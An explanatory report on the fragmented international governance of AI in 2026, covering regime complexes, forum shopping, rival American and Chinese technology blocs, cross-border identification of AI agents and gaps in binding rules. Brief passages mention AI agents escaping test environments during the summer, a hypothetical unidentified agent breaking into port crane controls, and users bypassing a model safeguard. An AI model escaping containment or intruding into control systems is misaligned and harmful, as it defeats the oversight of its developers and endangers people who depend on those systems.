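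The Carnegie Endowment accepts that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that dissatisfied countries can set up rival bodies. It cites climate policy as its main example of a regime complex that works, but warns that disagreement among the major powers has left the rules for cyberspace extremely fragmented.

These weaknesses matter more for some tasks than for others. One good scientific panel can inform every government, even if three others produce poor reports. Countries can also share computing power reasonably well through separate arrangements, since a chip pool in East Africa can operate without one in the Caribbean. The weaknesses matter more for a limit on dangerous training, because a single country outside it could produce the model that everyone else had agreed not to build. Carnegie's argument is therefore persuasive for most of AI governance but much weaker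 for preventing a catastrophe.

### Harmless variety and harmful division

Governments can have different rules without much harm if companies can follow all of them and the differences don't leave dangerous gaps. For example, California and the EU might ask a developer to report the same incident on different forms, which would mean extra paperwork. Officials can reduce that work by coordinating their rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, partly because incompatible reports would be hard to compare.

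Divided rule-making does more damage when governments use it to avoid rules. In the long dispute over intellectual property, rich countries moved the issue out of a UN body where poorer countries had more influence and eventually into the WTO. An AI power could similarly send every proposal it disliked to the forum least able to act on it.

Countries have many such forums to choose from. The United Arab Emirates has signed the San Francisco and Children First declarations and the Nordic call, and has joined Pax Silica and a group that supports the G7's Hiroshima process. Joining so many may reflect wide interests, but none of these commitments is legally binding. Countries that want binding rules can also choose their forum. Most countries in the weapons talks supported work towards a treaty, so they could leave the UN process and write one themselves, as countries did with landmines. The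 countries with the most advanced AI weapons would probably stay out of it.

Incompatible technical standards cause a different kind of harm by making AI agents hard to identify across borders. Suppose a Chilean exporter's AI agent tries to book space at a Chinese port. The agent carries an American certificate that names its developer, but the port's software recognises only agents whose owners have registered in China. The port can turn the agent away or let it in unidentified. If an unidentified agent later breaks into the cranes' control systems, investigators won't know whom to contact.

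Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the United States and China might split on standards for AI agents, but this is still a forecast. Biometric Update points out that digital identity documents already work poorly across borders because their standards developed separately.

The most serious division would be between rival technology blocs, each with its own chips, models and safety tests. Evidence of such a split has grown in 2026. The American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization expanded or took shape in the summer, and no Western country had joined the Chinese body. The State Department also plans to fund a system for certifying where chips and minerals come from, starting with Panama's ports. Inspectors would need such records to track chips under a treaty, but the records would be of limited use if only one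 bloc kept and trusted them.

The American order in June gave other countries another reason to worry about depending on one bloc. It required Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after reports that users could bypass a safeguard. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica now want reassurance that they will keep access.

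The blocs are not fully separate, however. Some companies mix American and Chinese models, or choose Chinese ones because they are cheaper or easier to get. Participants in the July discussion dismissed the Chinese organisation as mostly "optics", and several couldn't see what Pax Silica offered its members. They also noted that Chinese law uses the same broad categories of risk as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems. Sharing those categories will make it easier for officials to write common tests.

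Cihon and colleagues suggest three questions for judging a scattered system, and they give a mixed result for 2026:

- **Do the rules conflict?** Not much, because few of them bind anyone. The clearest conflicts are over chips and access to models.
- **Do the bodies coordinate?** To some extent. Testing institutes run joint exercises, and the updated Hiroshima process encourages companies to use an existing system for classifying incidents. China and the United States mostly coordinate with their own partners.
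- **Do they fill the gaps?** Hardly. No international body can make a company secure its test environments, although that is where the summer's agents escaped, and no binding agreement covers AI weapons.

So far, missing rules are a bigger problem than conflicting ones. Merging the existing bodies would do little to fill the gaps, because the merged body would have the same members, and the same two governments would still refuse to be bound. The UN General Assembly's informal meeting on responsible AI, due on 15 December, could at least settle which body should define a reportable incident. The growing separation between the American and Chinese blocs is more dangerous in the long run, because countries that have built their ports, hospitals and armies around one bloc's technology will find it very expensive to switch.
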